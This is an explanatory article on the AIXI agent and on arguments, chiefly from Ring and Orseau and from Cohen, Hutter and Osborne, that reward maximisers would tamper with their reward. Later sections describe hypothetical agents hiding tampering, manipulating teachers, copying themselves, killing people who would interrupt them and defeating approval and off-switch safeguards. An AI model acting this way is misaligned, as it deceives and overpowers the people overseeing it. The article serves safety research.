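# Whether AIXI-style optimal agents are inherently dangerous, and why safe objectives for general intelligence are hard to specify

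## What AIXI is, and how the dispute about its safety began

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the early 2000s and set it out in full in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent starts with no knowledge of its world, learns from experience, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. Nobody can build it, because working out even one action exactly would take infinite computation. AI safety researchers study it anyway because its definition is complete and fits in one line of mathematics, so they can try to derive from it how a machine of unlimited ability would treat the people who reward it.

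Researchers disagree about whether AIXI would be dangerous. Some hold that it would seize control of whatever delivers its reward and get rid of anyone who might interfere. Others think AIXI is too unlike any buildable machine for this argument to matter, or point to blind spots that could make the agent fail long before it became dangerous. The dispute also raised the question of what any other general intelligence should maximise if reward is the wrong objective. Attempts to specify an alternative have so far run into their own problems.

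Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, defend the study of such idealised agents by comparing it with astronautics before Sputnik, when scientists used physical law to analyse spacecraft that no one could yet launch. They grant that models like AIXI may never lead to a useful design. They liken AIXI to a chess computer with vast computing power, which could play perfectly by going through every possible combination of moves. AIXI considers every possible action in every way the universe might be.

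### The agent and its environment

In the model, an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent emits an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. The cycles repeat until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's life. Rewards can be very sparse. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

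The "environment" is everything that turns the agent's actions into its percepts. For a robot in a laboratory, it includes the laboratory, the wire that carries the reward signal and the person who presses the reward button. The computation that picks the actions is assumed to lie outside the environment and to interact with it only through actions and percepts. Writers on the subject call this assumption the Cartesian boundary.

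### The universal prior

The agent does not know which environment it faces, so Hutter has it consider every computable environment, an approach that builds on Ray Solomonoff's work on induction in the 1960s. An environment is computable if some program, given the agent's actions, can output the observations and rewards that follow. A weighting called the universal prior gives each program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and an 11-bit program has half that.

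The numbers can be understood as the chance of writing a particular program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, which is $2^{-n}$ for a program of $n$ bits. Hutter traces the universal prior to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Ockham, who would select the simplest. The prior keeps every consistent hypothesis but gives simpler ones more weight.

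The agent then learns by deleting programs that contradict its observations. Suppose it has pressed a button three times and received a reward of 1 each time. Any program in which the button never gives a reward is deleted. A short program in which the button always gives a reward remains, and so does a longer one in which it gives three rewards and then stops. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, so the short program dominates the forecast for the fourth press, but the longer one retains some weight until a fourth reward rules it out. All these programs are deterministic, but Hutter also covers noisy environments, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

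A program's length depends on the programming language, so Hutter measures all lengths on a fixed reference computer, a universal Turing machine $U$. Someone who prefers another machine can put an interpreter of fixed length, say $c$ bits, in front of every program, which reduces each program's weight by at most a factor of $2^c$. For a system that only makes predictions, enough data will outweigh a fixed factor. An agent that acts can rely on this less, because its early choices determine which data it sees.

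### Planning, and the equation

AIXI chooses an action by searching through every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to the end of its life, evaluating them from the end backwards. The calculation takes the highest value among the possible actions at each of the agent's turns and averages over the possible percepts at each of the environment's turns, weighting each percept by the weight of the surviving programs that produce it. Chess programs work in a similar way, except that they assume the opponent will make the most damaging reply instead of averaging over the possible replies.

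Maximising and averaging have to alternate because later actions can depend on what the agent observes before taking them. Suppose an agent has two cycles left and faces two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1. Two equally weighted programs place the reward behind different doors. In the first cycle the agent can read a sign that identifies the correct door, but it can open a door only in the second. A plan fixed in advance, such as "look, then go left", has an expected reward of 0.5. The alternating calculation gives 1, since in each branch the agent has read the sign before it picks a door. So AIXI gathers information when doing so raises its expected reward, without a separate instruction to explore.

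The search is large even for toy problems. With two actions and two possible percepts, a tree ten cycles deep has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, end points.

Hutter compresses the whole agent into one line, which defines its action in cycle $k$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ when the machine $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. The total is the weight of one complete history, past and future together. The past is already fixed, so a program that conflicts with it contributes nothing. Dividing by the weight of the past would turn these totals into proper probabilities, but the formula omits this step because the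 divisor is the same for every action and cannot change which one scores highest.

The bracket $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last. Each $\sum$ over a percept $o_ir_i$ is one of the averages, and each $\max$ over an action $a_i$ is one of the agent's later choices, nested in the order they would occur. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the best action instead of its value. The number $m$ sets the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. Some variants replace the fixed end point with a discount factor that gives less weight to later rewards.

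Much of the later dispute depends on the fact that $r$ is part of the percept. It is a number that arrives as input alongside the camera image, and the programs $q$ predict it in the same way that they predict the image. The formula has no term for people, or for the state of the world that the designers had in mind when they set up the reward. A person's wishes or survival can affect the choice of action only if some program that fits the data makes future rewards depend on them. The argument that AIXI would take over its own reward channel starts from these limits of the formula.

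### What "optimal" means

Hutter and his student Shane Legg proposed a measure of intelligence that scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, and Hutter says it "could therefore be called the most intelligent agent". But AIXI chooses its actions using the same weighting over environments, so the result is nearly true by definition. "Optimal" means having the highest expected reward under the universal prior, which does not determine how well the agent will do in the one environment it inhabits.

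Hutter also cites properties that depend less on the prior. No other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. A variant of AIXI is also what he calls self-optimising, meaning that its accumulated reward in the long run matches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. He concedes that the available notions of optimality are unsatisfying, because some are weaker than one would like and others are too strong for any agent to meet.

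The prior can determine which action is optimal. Suppose that after some experience only two programs fit the data, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has one choice left. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 whichever program is right. Action B gives 0.6 if the 3-bit program is right and 0 if the 5-bit program is right. The expected reward of B is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is less than 0.5, so the optimal action is A.

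Now suppose that the second program needs more bits, and change nothing else.

| Length of second program | Probabilities of the two programs | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | A |
| 6 bits | 0.89 and 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.53 | B |
| 7 bits | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 | B |

B becomes the better choice once the 3-bit program is more than five times as probable as its rival, and one extra bit is enough for that. Both programs fit the evidence perfectly in every row. The difference comes entirely from the second program's length, which depends on the reference machine the designer chooses. If the second program is the true one, an agent that computes everything correctly under the 7-bit assignment takes B and gets nothing, but it is still optimal in Hutter's sense. Because the agent maximises only $r$,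 its optimality doesn't show whether the outcome is good or bad for anyone else.

### Incomputability and the bounded version

The last sum in the equation ranges over infinitely many programs, and some of them run forever without printing the next percept. No general procedure can distinguish those from programs that are merely slow, so no computer can evaluate the formula. Hutter describes AIXI as limit-computable, meaning a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but could never confirm that they had settled. Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that the guesses are guaranteed to settle only on an action within some small margin of the best.

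Hutter also designed a version called AIXI*tl*, which limits the programs it considers to length $l$ and their running time per cycle to $t$. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents it as a "best vote" algorithm. Each program that votes is a complete policy, which takes the history so far and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. A policy with an inflated estimate would win every vote, so AIXI*tl* first searches through proofs up to a certain length and admits only policies that provably never overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs all the admitted policies and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that no policy ranks above AIXI*tl* if it meets both limits and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward.

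AIXI*tl* needs roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps of computation for every action. A length limit of 100 bits, about thirteen characters of text, allows some 10³⁰ programs. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a set of mailing-list messages on Hutter's website, bluntly describes AIXI*tl* as trying every program of a given length and running the best one, with the overhead of all the others hidden in the "constant factor" of the optimality result. The contributor found the work exciting as theory but doubted that anyone would get a working general AI this way. Hutter agrees that AIXI*tl* is intractable. Looser approximations have done better. MC-AIXI-CTW, which borrows its prediction method from data compression and samples possible futures instead of searching them all, learned tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, with no prior knowledge of the rules.

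The worrying results that Muehlhauser and Hibbard survey also apply to computable relatives of AIXI that operate in environments with a finite amount of information, so AIXI's incomputability does not settle the question of safety.

### How the dispute began

An early public dispute over AIXI was about its competence. In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's), Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had found a fair challenge that AIXI*tl* would fail and a reasoner of comparable size would pass. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit devoted to the risks of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He defined success by reward alone, so the challenge did not concern the agent's safety. Legg guessed that it involved mathematical statements like those Gödel constructed,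 which are true but unprovable within a given system. Yudkowsky said it did not, and that he would expect AIXI*tl* to beat humans easily at recognising such statements.

His actual objection concerned situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A person playing against an exact copy of themselves can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. AIXI*tl* has trouble reasoning this way because it needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps to choose an action, while each policy inside it has only $t$ steps, too few to simulate an opponent of the same kind.

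By 2011 researchers were writing formal papers on the danger of such agents, including one by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau and another by Daniel Dewey, both on how AIXI-like agents would treat the source of their rewards. AIXI also became part of a much wider argument through a conversation that year between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute. They spoke by telephone on 10 May and continued by email into June. Karnofsky asked why anyone would need to build an AI that acts (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). If a computer can calculate what the world will look like after each possible action, he suggested, its designers can have it only print the result, much as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. Tallinn answered that such a system would be unstable, because somebody would only have to connect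 a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal to cause a disaster. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and was also on the call, said that the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were vague enough that they might not apply at all to what actually happened.

A year later GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors, for reasons Karnofsky (2012) gave in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He thought that an AGI built to maximise even a carefully designed "Friendly" objective would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a catastrophic result above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument, because complex plans usually fail when there is no feedback along the way. He also accused the institute of neglecting the difference between agents and tools. A tool, in his sense,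 works out the best action and explains it to a person but does not carry it out.

An early comment on Karnofsky's post warned that if Hutter designed a "tool" AI, it would kill him "just like AIXI does", and that "safe math is rare and hard". Karnofsky did not regard AIXI as a promising route to a safe system. He discussed it in the follow-up discussion because it was highly formalised, which made it possible to ask precisely what a tool would compute and where the danger might enter.

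Yudkowsky published his full reply in June 2012. He argued that a phrase like "just make suggestions" is only English, and that its dangers appear when somebody tries to turn it into mathematics. He used AIXI as an example of what a reader can learn from an exact definition. Most people who design an AGI, he wrote, respond to criticism by protesting that they meant something else. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter was an exception because he had defined AIXI so exactly that, after some discussion with people from the institute, he came to see that it would kill its users and take control of its reward button.

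When a reader wrote to ask Hutter about this, he replied that he had never said so and that these were "mainly open questions". Yudkowsky stood by his recollection but allowed that he might have misremembered. He recalled Hutter responding to the problem with a modified equation, in which the agent discounts the future so steeply that it ignores anything more than a few seconds away and would sit and press its button. Yudkowsky's colleague Carl Shulman had seemed to back him up, but the conversation Shulman remembered overhearing was with another computer scientist, Jürgen Schmidhuber.

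Hutter's published views fall between the two accounts. In his 2005 book he wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers, and that any intelligence superior to ours would be capable of this. He expected AIXI to avoid tampering directly with its own reward because the long-term consequences would be bad, which is also why most people avoid hard drugs. His 2012 survey, which he recommended to the reader who had asked, keeps to that position. In it, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI "brain" loose in society, whose reward combines the condition of its battery and body with marks from human teachers. His answer to whether it would hack its reward system is "Likely no, since long-term reward would be small (death)". He lists threats against the teacher as a form of manipulation, but offers no such reassurance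 about them. He leaves open whether pure reward maximisers would turn out to be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly, and wanted researchers to investigate this and several other questions before anyone risked the experiment.

By 2012 Hutter had accepted in print that agents like AIXI might threaten people for reward. He had not accepted, at least in these works, that they would kill people, and the claim that he privately changed his mind rests on Yudkowsky's disputed memory. The argument about AIXI's safety depends little on who is right about this, since the equation is public and anyone can check what follows from it. Hutter later did some of that checking himself in a 2022 paper with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, in which they argued that sufficiently advanced agents would probably intervene in the provision of their own reward, with catastrophic consequences.

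In 2026 Cole Wyeth founded AIXI Labs, a London non-profit with a core team of three, to study AI risk through variants of AIXI. Hutter is its research director. The group wants to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence could threaten human survival. It also plans to test whether agents built from large language models show the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that the theory predicts.

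## Why a reward maximiser would take control of its reward

Hutter expected AIXI to leave its reward channel alone because tampering, like taking hard drugs, would bring little reward in the long run. Two formal papers suggest otherwise. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave several AIXI-like agents the means to rewrite their own inputs and worked out which would use it. In 2022, Hutter himself, with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, described how an agent without such means could come to suspect that tampering would increase its reward, and then test that suspicion.

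Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with how it is produced or delivered. Older texts call it wireheading. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to laboratory rats that neglected eating so they could activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

Tampering differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon discovers it can do both by turning in circles. The reward signal works as designed, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls this reward hacking and treats wireheading as the special case in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A better-chosen reward would fix the robot's behaviour, but it would not help against an agent that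 can overwrite the measurement, whatever is being measured.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a "delusion box". The box sits between the inner environment and the agent's sensors and can alter observations. Each action has one part that acts on the inner environment and another that is a small program the box runs on the incoming observation. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

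The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. Ring and Orseau think a capable agent would probably find one, because anything that acts in the real world has considerable control over its immediate surroundings. Their agents don't know about the box in advance, so the argument assumes that each has explored enough to consider the box likely enough to exist for the conclusion to follow.

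They compare four agents, which all plan as AIXI does but differ in what they try to maximise.

The reward-maximising agent is the general type to which AIXI belongs. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the highest possible value. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously supposes a perfect reward in every world without a box. Using it is therefore better once

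$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, once}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. Both estimates are biased against tampering, so the agent may well start earlier.

This agent has to overwrite only its reward. It can leave the camera image and everything else untouched, and it has no false beliefs about the world. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to drug use, but they point out that the agent, unlike a drug user, can still reason and receive information. That weakens Hutter's analogy, because drugs reduce long-run reward partly by damaging the user, and the box does no damage. Tampering would reduce the agent's long-run reward only if something else went wrong afterwards, such as somebody switching the agent off.

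*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, illustrates wireheading with a small grid world in which one tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest feasible number, roughly 10¹⁶. *AIXIjs* describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do.

The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when it reaches a set goal and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay halves the value. The test for reaching the goal uses only the agent's observations, so the agent can pass it by having the box forge them. Suppose the goal takes ten actions to achieve in the world, but three forged observations are enough to pass the test. Ring and Orseau estimate that forging is the better plan if the probability of the box exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. A much lower probability is enough for this agent than for the reward maximiser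 because forging also saves time.

The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. A box that always outputs the same thing is much easier to predict than the world. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will switch to the box as soon as it thinks that one more likely than not exists, since it makes fewer mistakes in learning that there is a box than in learning how the whole world works. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to replace its observations and so blinds itself.

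The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many candidate environments as it can, so it values observations it could not predict. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not consistently use the box, and they suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and avoid the words "theorem" and "proof" for most of them. Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, although they look formal. The largest gap is in the case of the knowledge-seeker, where the statement covers only a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave the same way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the result depends on the delusion box being unable to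 generate random observations, since an agent that wants unpredictable input could otherwise get it endlessly from coin tosses.

The argument that a reward maximiser would take control of its reward depends mainly on the inequality, and its weak point is the assumption about exploration. An agent has to learn that the box exists before it can prefer it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. An AIXI that earned a good reward early on might therefore never look for the box. However, Hibbard observes that the arguments work for any way of assigning probabilities to environments, so abandoning the universal prior would not remove the incentive to take control of the reward.

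### Two explanations of the same reward

Ring and Orseau built the means of tampering into their model. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from a setup in which nobody intended the agent to be able to tamper. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that shows how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

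Designers usually can't measure what they care about, and a mistaken measurement could cause trouble of its own. The box is there to remove that problem, since the number on its display is always right. According to an account of the argument in The Conversation, the danger doesn't depend on evil or foolish operators who give the wrong rewards at the wrong times.

The agent has to work out where its rewards come from, since the mechanism that produces them is part of its environment. At least two hypotheses fit its observations. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. The names refer to how far the source of the reward is from the agent's computation. Other proximal models equate the reward with the signal on a wire behind the camera or the value in a memory cell.

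AIXI cannot tell from ordinary experience which of the two hypotheses is true. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses $\check r$ for the inner reward, which the designers meant to send, and $r$ for the reward the agent observes. It writes $r = d(\check r)$, where $d$ stands for whatever happens to the reward on the way. As long as nothing interferes, the two rewards are equal at every step, so both hypotheses fit the data. AIXI rules out a hypothesis only when it contradicts the data, so more experience of this kind would not eliminate either one.

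Telling the two models apart requires putting something between the box and the camera. If the agent holds up a piece of paper with a different number, the camera reads the paper and the agent receives that number as its reward, which refutes the distal model. The test could only come out this way, because the reward physically travels through the camera. An agent that concludes that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers holds a belief that, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute".

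The same ambiguity arises in more ordinary setups. If a person types in how satisfied they are, the distal model is that reward comes from the person's satisfaction, and the proximal model is that it comes from the keystrokes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving a computer's memory. An AI earns reward for satisfying many different requests, and each time, the same memory location receives a high value. An AI that understood how its computer worked could recognise that high value as the common cause of all its past successes.

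### The six assumptions

An agent can consider both models and still not tamper with its reward. Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions to argue that the ambiguity leads to tampering, and that tampering leads to harm. Cohen restates and defends the assumptions by number in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| No. | Assumption | Step that depends on it |
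|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does. | The agent thinks of the proximal model as well as the distal one. |
| 2 | An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding. | It considers whether to test the two models. |
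| 3 | It is unlikely to have a large built-in bias against the proximal model and in favour of the distal one. | The proximal model keeps enough probability to deserve a test. |
| 4 | Experiments that separate the two models are possible, and cost little whichever model is true. | The agent runs a test and learns that reward follows the camera. |
| 5 | If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. | Some course of action gives the agent lasting control of its reward. |
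| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible. | People who try to stop the agent fail. |

The sixth assumption concerns the conflict that follows tampering, and so belongs to the argument about harm.

To support the first assumption, Cohen gives the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. It could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what lay behind the depression and what might help. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*), he adds an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game guessing what produces reward and testing its guesses. AIXI satisfies the assumption by construction, because its hypotheses include every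 computable environment. Whether trained systems pursue reward at all is a separate dispute.

AIXI also satisfies the second assumption, since its planning takes account of what it would learn from each action. Cohen lists the assumption because he has designed an agent that violates it. The pessimistic version of AIXI in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), which does not start exploring on its own, also violates it. Cohen doubts that developers would often build such an agent by accident, though he doesn't rule it out. He gives a 40 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least two in five very advanced agents whose makers take no special care to avoid his argument. He intended that estimate to be on the optimistic side.

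Several of the paper's assumptions are qualified with "likely" or "probably", so its conclusion is a conditional judgement about what advanced agents would do. Later papers cite it with different degrees of confidence. Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, write that under "mild assumptions" the policy with the highest long-term expected reward tampers with its reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the paper for the broader claim that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense, but qualifies that claim with "Arguably".

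### What a test is worth

How probable the agent must consider the proximal model before it tries to take control of its reward depends on how much reward it could gain or lose. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and would receive 0.6 per step by behaving honestly, for a total of 600. Covering the camera with a piece of paper that shows a 1 takes one step, in which the agent receives nothing. If the proximal model is true, the agent then receives 1 on each of the remaining 999 steps. If the distal model is true, the paper doesn't increase its reward, so the agent removes it and goes back to receiving 0.6 per step.

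Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the proximal model. The expected total with the test is

$$999 \times \big(p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0.6\big) = 599.4 + 399.6\,p.$$

The expected reward from testing exceeds 600 once $p$ is above about 0.0015. At $p = 0.5$, the agent expects 799.2 from testing and 600 from honesty. Testing would actually yield 999, because the designers have wired the reward through the camera, so the proximal model is true.

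Ring and Orseau's threshold for the same honest reward was about 0.71. Their estimate gives a failed attempt no value, whereas this agent loses one step's reward and then returns to work. When an agent can test tampering reversibly and lose little reward, tampering is attractive even if the agent thinks it very unlikely to succeed.

Under the universal prior, these probabilities correspond to program lengths, and each additional bit in the proximal program halves its weight relative to the distal one. The table below keeps the rewards the same and varies only the number of steps left.

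| Steps left | Probability needed for a test | Most extra bits the proximal program can have |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000015 | 19 |

An agent with two steps left would never run the test, because it would lose more reward in one step than it could gain in the other. Cohen therefore regards short horizons as a straightforward way to undermine his argument, although an agent that looks only a few steps ahead is of little use for long projects. A longer horizon strengthens the incentive to test, but multiplying the horizon by a thousand adds only ten bits to the difference in program length that the agent will tolerate, so a moderately longer proximal program can cancel the incentive.

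### A prior that favours the distal model

Cohen accepts that some agents would consider the proximal model so unlikely that they would never test it. A chess program that has seen only chessboards can explain its rewards with a very simple world, which contains a board and where winning produces reward. The proximal model has to describe a planet, a computer that simulates a chess game, and a memory cell that records the result. This would take far more than nineteen additional bits, so a rational agent would assume the distal model.

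Cohen thinks this protection disappears in the tasks that make general agents valuable. An agent that acts in the wider world has to model computers, cameras and people anyway, so the hypothesis that reward depends on what the camera sees adds little to the length of its world model. It might even be the shorter of the two hypotheses, because AIXI already has to predict the camera image and could read the digits from its own prediction. He also expects developers to start many advanced agents from pre-trained models of the world, which would let the agents represent the physical details of the reward channel with little added complexity.

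He also argues that an agent dogmatic enough to dismiss the proximal model without evidence, when a person would find that model reasonable, would probably reject many other reasonable hypotheses and be less competent as a result. But this is an objection only to a general habit of dismissing hypotheses. A designer might still be able to build in one narrow bias without changing the rest of the agent's beliefs.

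One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested teaching the agent the distinction by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and marking the resulting rewards as false. Cohen replied that the marking would have to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button. The proximal model could then become "reward is what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button", which is slightly longer than before, while the distal model stays the same. He was interested in whether several such complications could make the proximal model so long that the agent ignored it. By the figures in the table, a small increase in length could be enough if the two models start out close in length. Nobody has shown how to guarantee that every proximal model becomes longer, including those that refer to the wire or the memory cell.

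AIXI's equation alone doesn't determine whether the third assumption holds, because changing the reference machine can shift program lengths by more than the ten or twenty bits at issue here. A designer could in principle choose a machine on which the distal program is much shorter. A badly chosen machine could do the reverse, or worse. A reply in the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* warns that a hypothesis with too much prior weight could leave AIXI persistently believing a deranged account of where reward comes from. Cohen's estimate, again meant as optimistic, is a 25 per cent chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35 per cent of the advanced agents he has in mind. As far as this assumption is concerned, the argument is strong for a general-purpose agent whose makers did nothing about the problem, and much weaker if they designed the agent's hypotheses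 with the problem in mind.

### Costly and punished experiments

The fourth assumption is that testing uses up little reward, and designers could try to make it use up more. If the test in the example used up 100 steps of reward instead of one, the agent would need to think the proximal model at least 17 per cent likely to run it. At 400 steps, it would not run the test even if it was certain of the result, because 600 steps at full reward yield no more than 1,000 steps of honest work.

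It is harder to ensure that every possible test requires a large sacrifice from the agent. Cohen points out that what matters is the test requiring the least sacrifice, and the agent has a vast range of actions to search for one. Anyone who claims that no such easy test exists is claiming that the operators have thought of everything a much more capable agent might try. He thinks they probably could not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever says they have. A chess program is again the exception, because it can act only by moving pieces and would struggle to arrange any test.

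The operators also cannot punish tampering by lowering the number on the box, because the lower number would have to pass through the camera that the agent has just covered. They have to act on the channel or the agent directly, by removing the paper or cutting the power.

The threat of a power cut can deter the agent from testing. At $p = 0.5$ the agent still prefers to test as long as the chance that the test leads to immediate and permanent shutdown is below about 25 per cent. Even an agent that was certain of the proximal model would be deterred by a risk of 40 per cent. These figures depend on the reward for honest work. If that reward were 0.1 a step instead of 0.6, the agent that was certain would accept a shutdown risk of almost 90 per cent. Deterrence works best on an agent that is already well rewarded, and it fails if the agent can find a test that nobody notices.

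An agent may also be able to predict that tampering would work without trying it, in which case punishing experiments would not stop it. Bengio and colleagues argue that even an agent watched closely throughout training, with no opportunity to tamper, could later work out that tampering is possible and reinterpret its past rewards as the product of a mechanism it could control. They compare it to a bear cub trained with fish, which grows into a grizzly and understands that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, whether or not it ever tried this as a cub. They add that an AI would need an advanced understanding of computing and machine learning to predict that such an untested plan would succeed.

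Cohen concedes that the fourth assumption does not hold for an agent that has stopped learning, since such an agent cannot use an experiment to revise its beliefs. He expects few developers to stop an agent's learning without a good reason, because advanced agents benefit so much from continuing to learn.

### A reward channel the agent cannot reach

The remaining objection is that the agent might understand the proximal model perfectly but be unable to tamper with its reward. Ring and Orseau rule out this case by assumption, since their agents can program the delusion box directly. For AIXI, it depends on the environment. If AIXI can change the number it receives only by changing the state of the world that the designers care about, it can't tamper with its reward.

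The fifth assumption requires anyone who claims to have built such a channel to give an argument that rules out interference in principle. A list of the attacks they have thought of and blocked is not enough. Cohen believes such an argument is possible for some designs. His example seals the agent in a room with a human operator and ends the agent's episode of reward if the seal is threatened. He doubts that many developers would go to that trouble unless they were specifically trying to block his argument.

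Sealing the hardware would still leave part of the reward channel exposed. When people give the rewards, their judgements are part of the channel between the world and the number the agent receives, and an agent that can talk to them has some influence over what they enter. Hutter's warning about manipulated teachers applies here.

When an interviewer proposed tamper-proof wires and a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, Cohen answered that his argument already assumes the reward channel is hard to reach. Controlling the channel briefly would be worth little to an agent with a long horizon if the operators noticed and shut the agent down. He said the agent "would really have to take over the world" to keep its reward at the maximum.

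## From controlling the reward to harming people

An agent that has fixed its reward at the maximum might do nothing else. If AIXI covers its camera with a piece of paper that shows a 1, it could collect reward for as long as it runs without endangering its owners, though it would be useless to them. The tampering causes harm only if people might interrupt it or need the resources the agent would use to protect it. The agent must also give distant rewards enough weight to make protection worthwhile, and have a plan that would work against people who resist.

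### Interruption and resources

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an account of the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, describes a hypothetical agent that earns reward when its camera detects a smile. The agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. Owners who paid for a working machine would want to take it off, but the agent could still plan as well as before, and it might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

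Killing people is only one way to prevent an interruption. The agent could also hide what it had done, persuade its owners to leave the photograph alone, or copy itself to a place they could not reach. AIXI would choose whichever plan had the highest expected reward, whether or not it killed people.

People could later discover what an agent has been hiding, so an agent with a long horizon may rely on secrecy only until it has more secure protection. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues that such an agent would defeat two common safeguards. The first is to have a person approve each action. The agent would then have to choose actions that don't look suspicious, but any workable plan to gain power already required that. The second is to build the agent to plan as though nobody could ever press its off-switch, so that it has no reason to guard the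 switch. Cohen replies that the agent could still foresee somebody unplugging or bombing it, so it might launch a second program to keep protecting the reward channel after the original had stopped.

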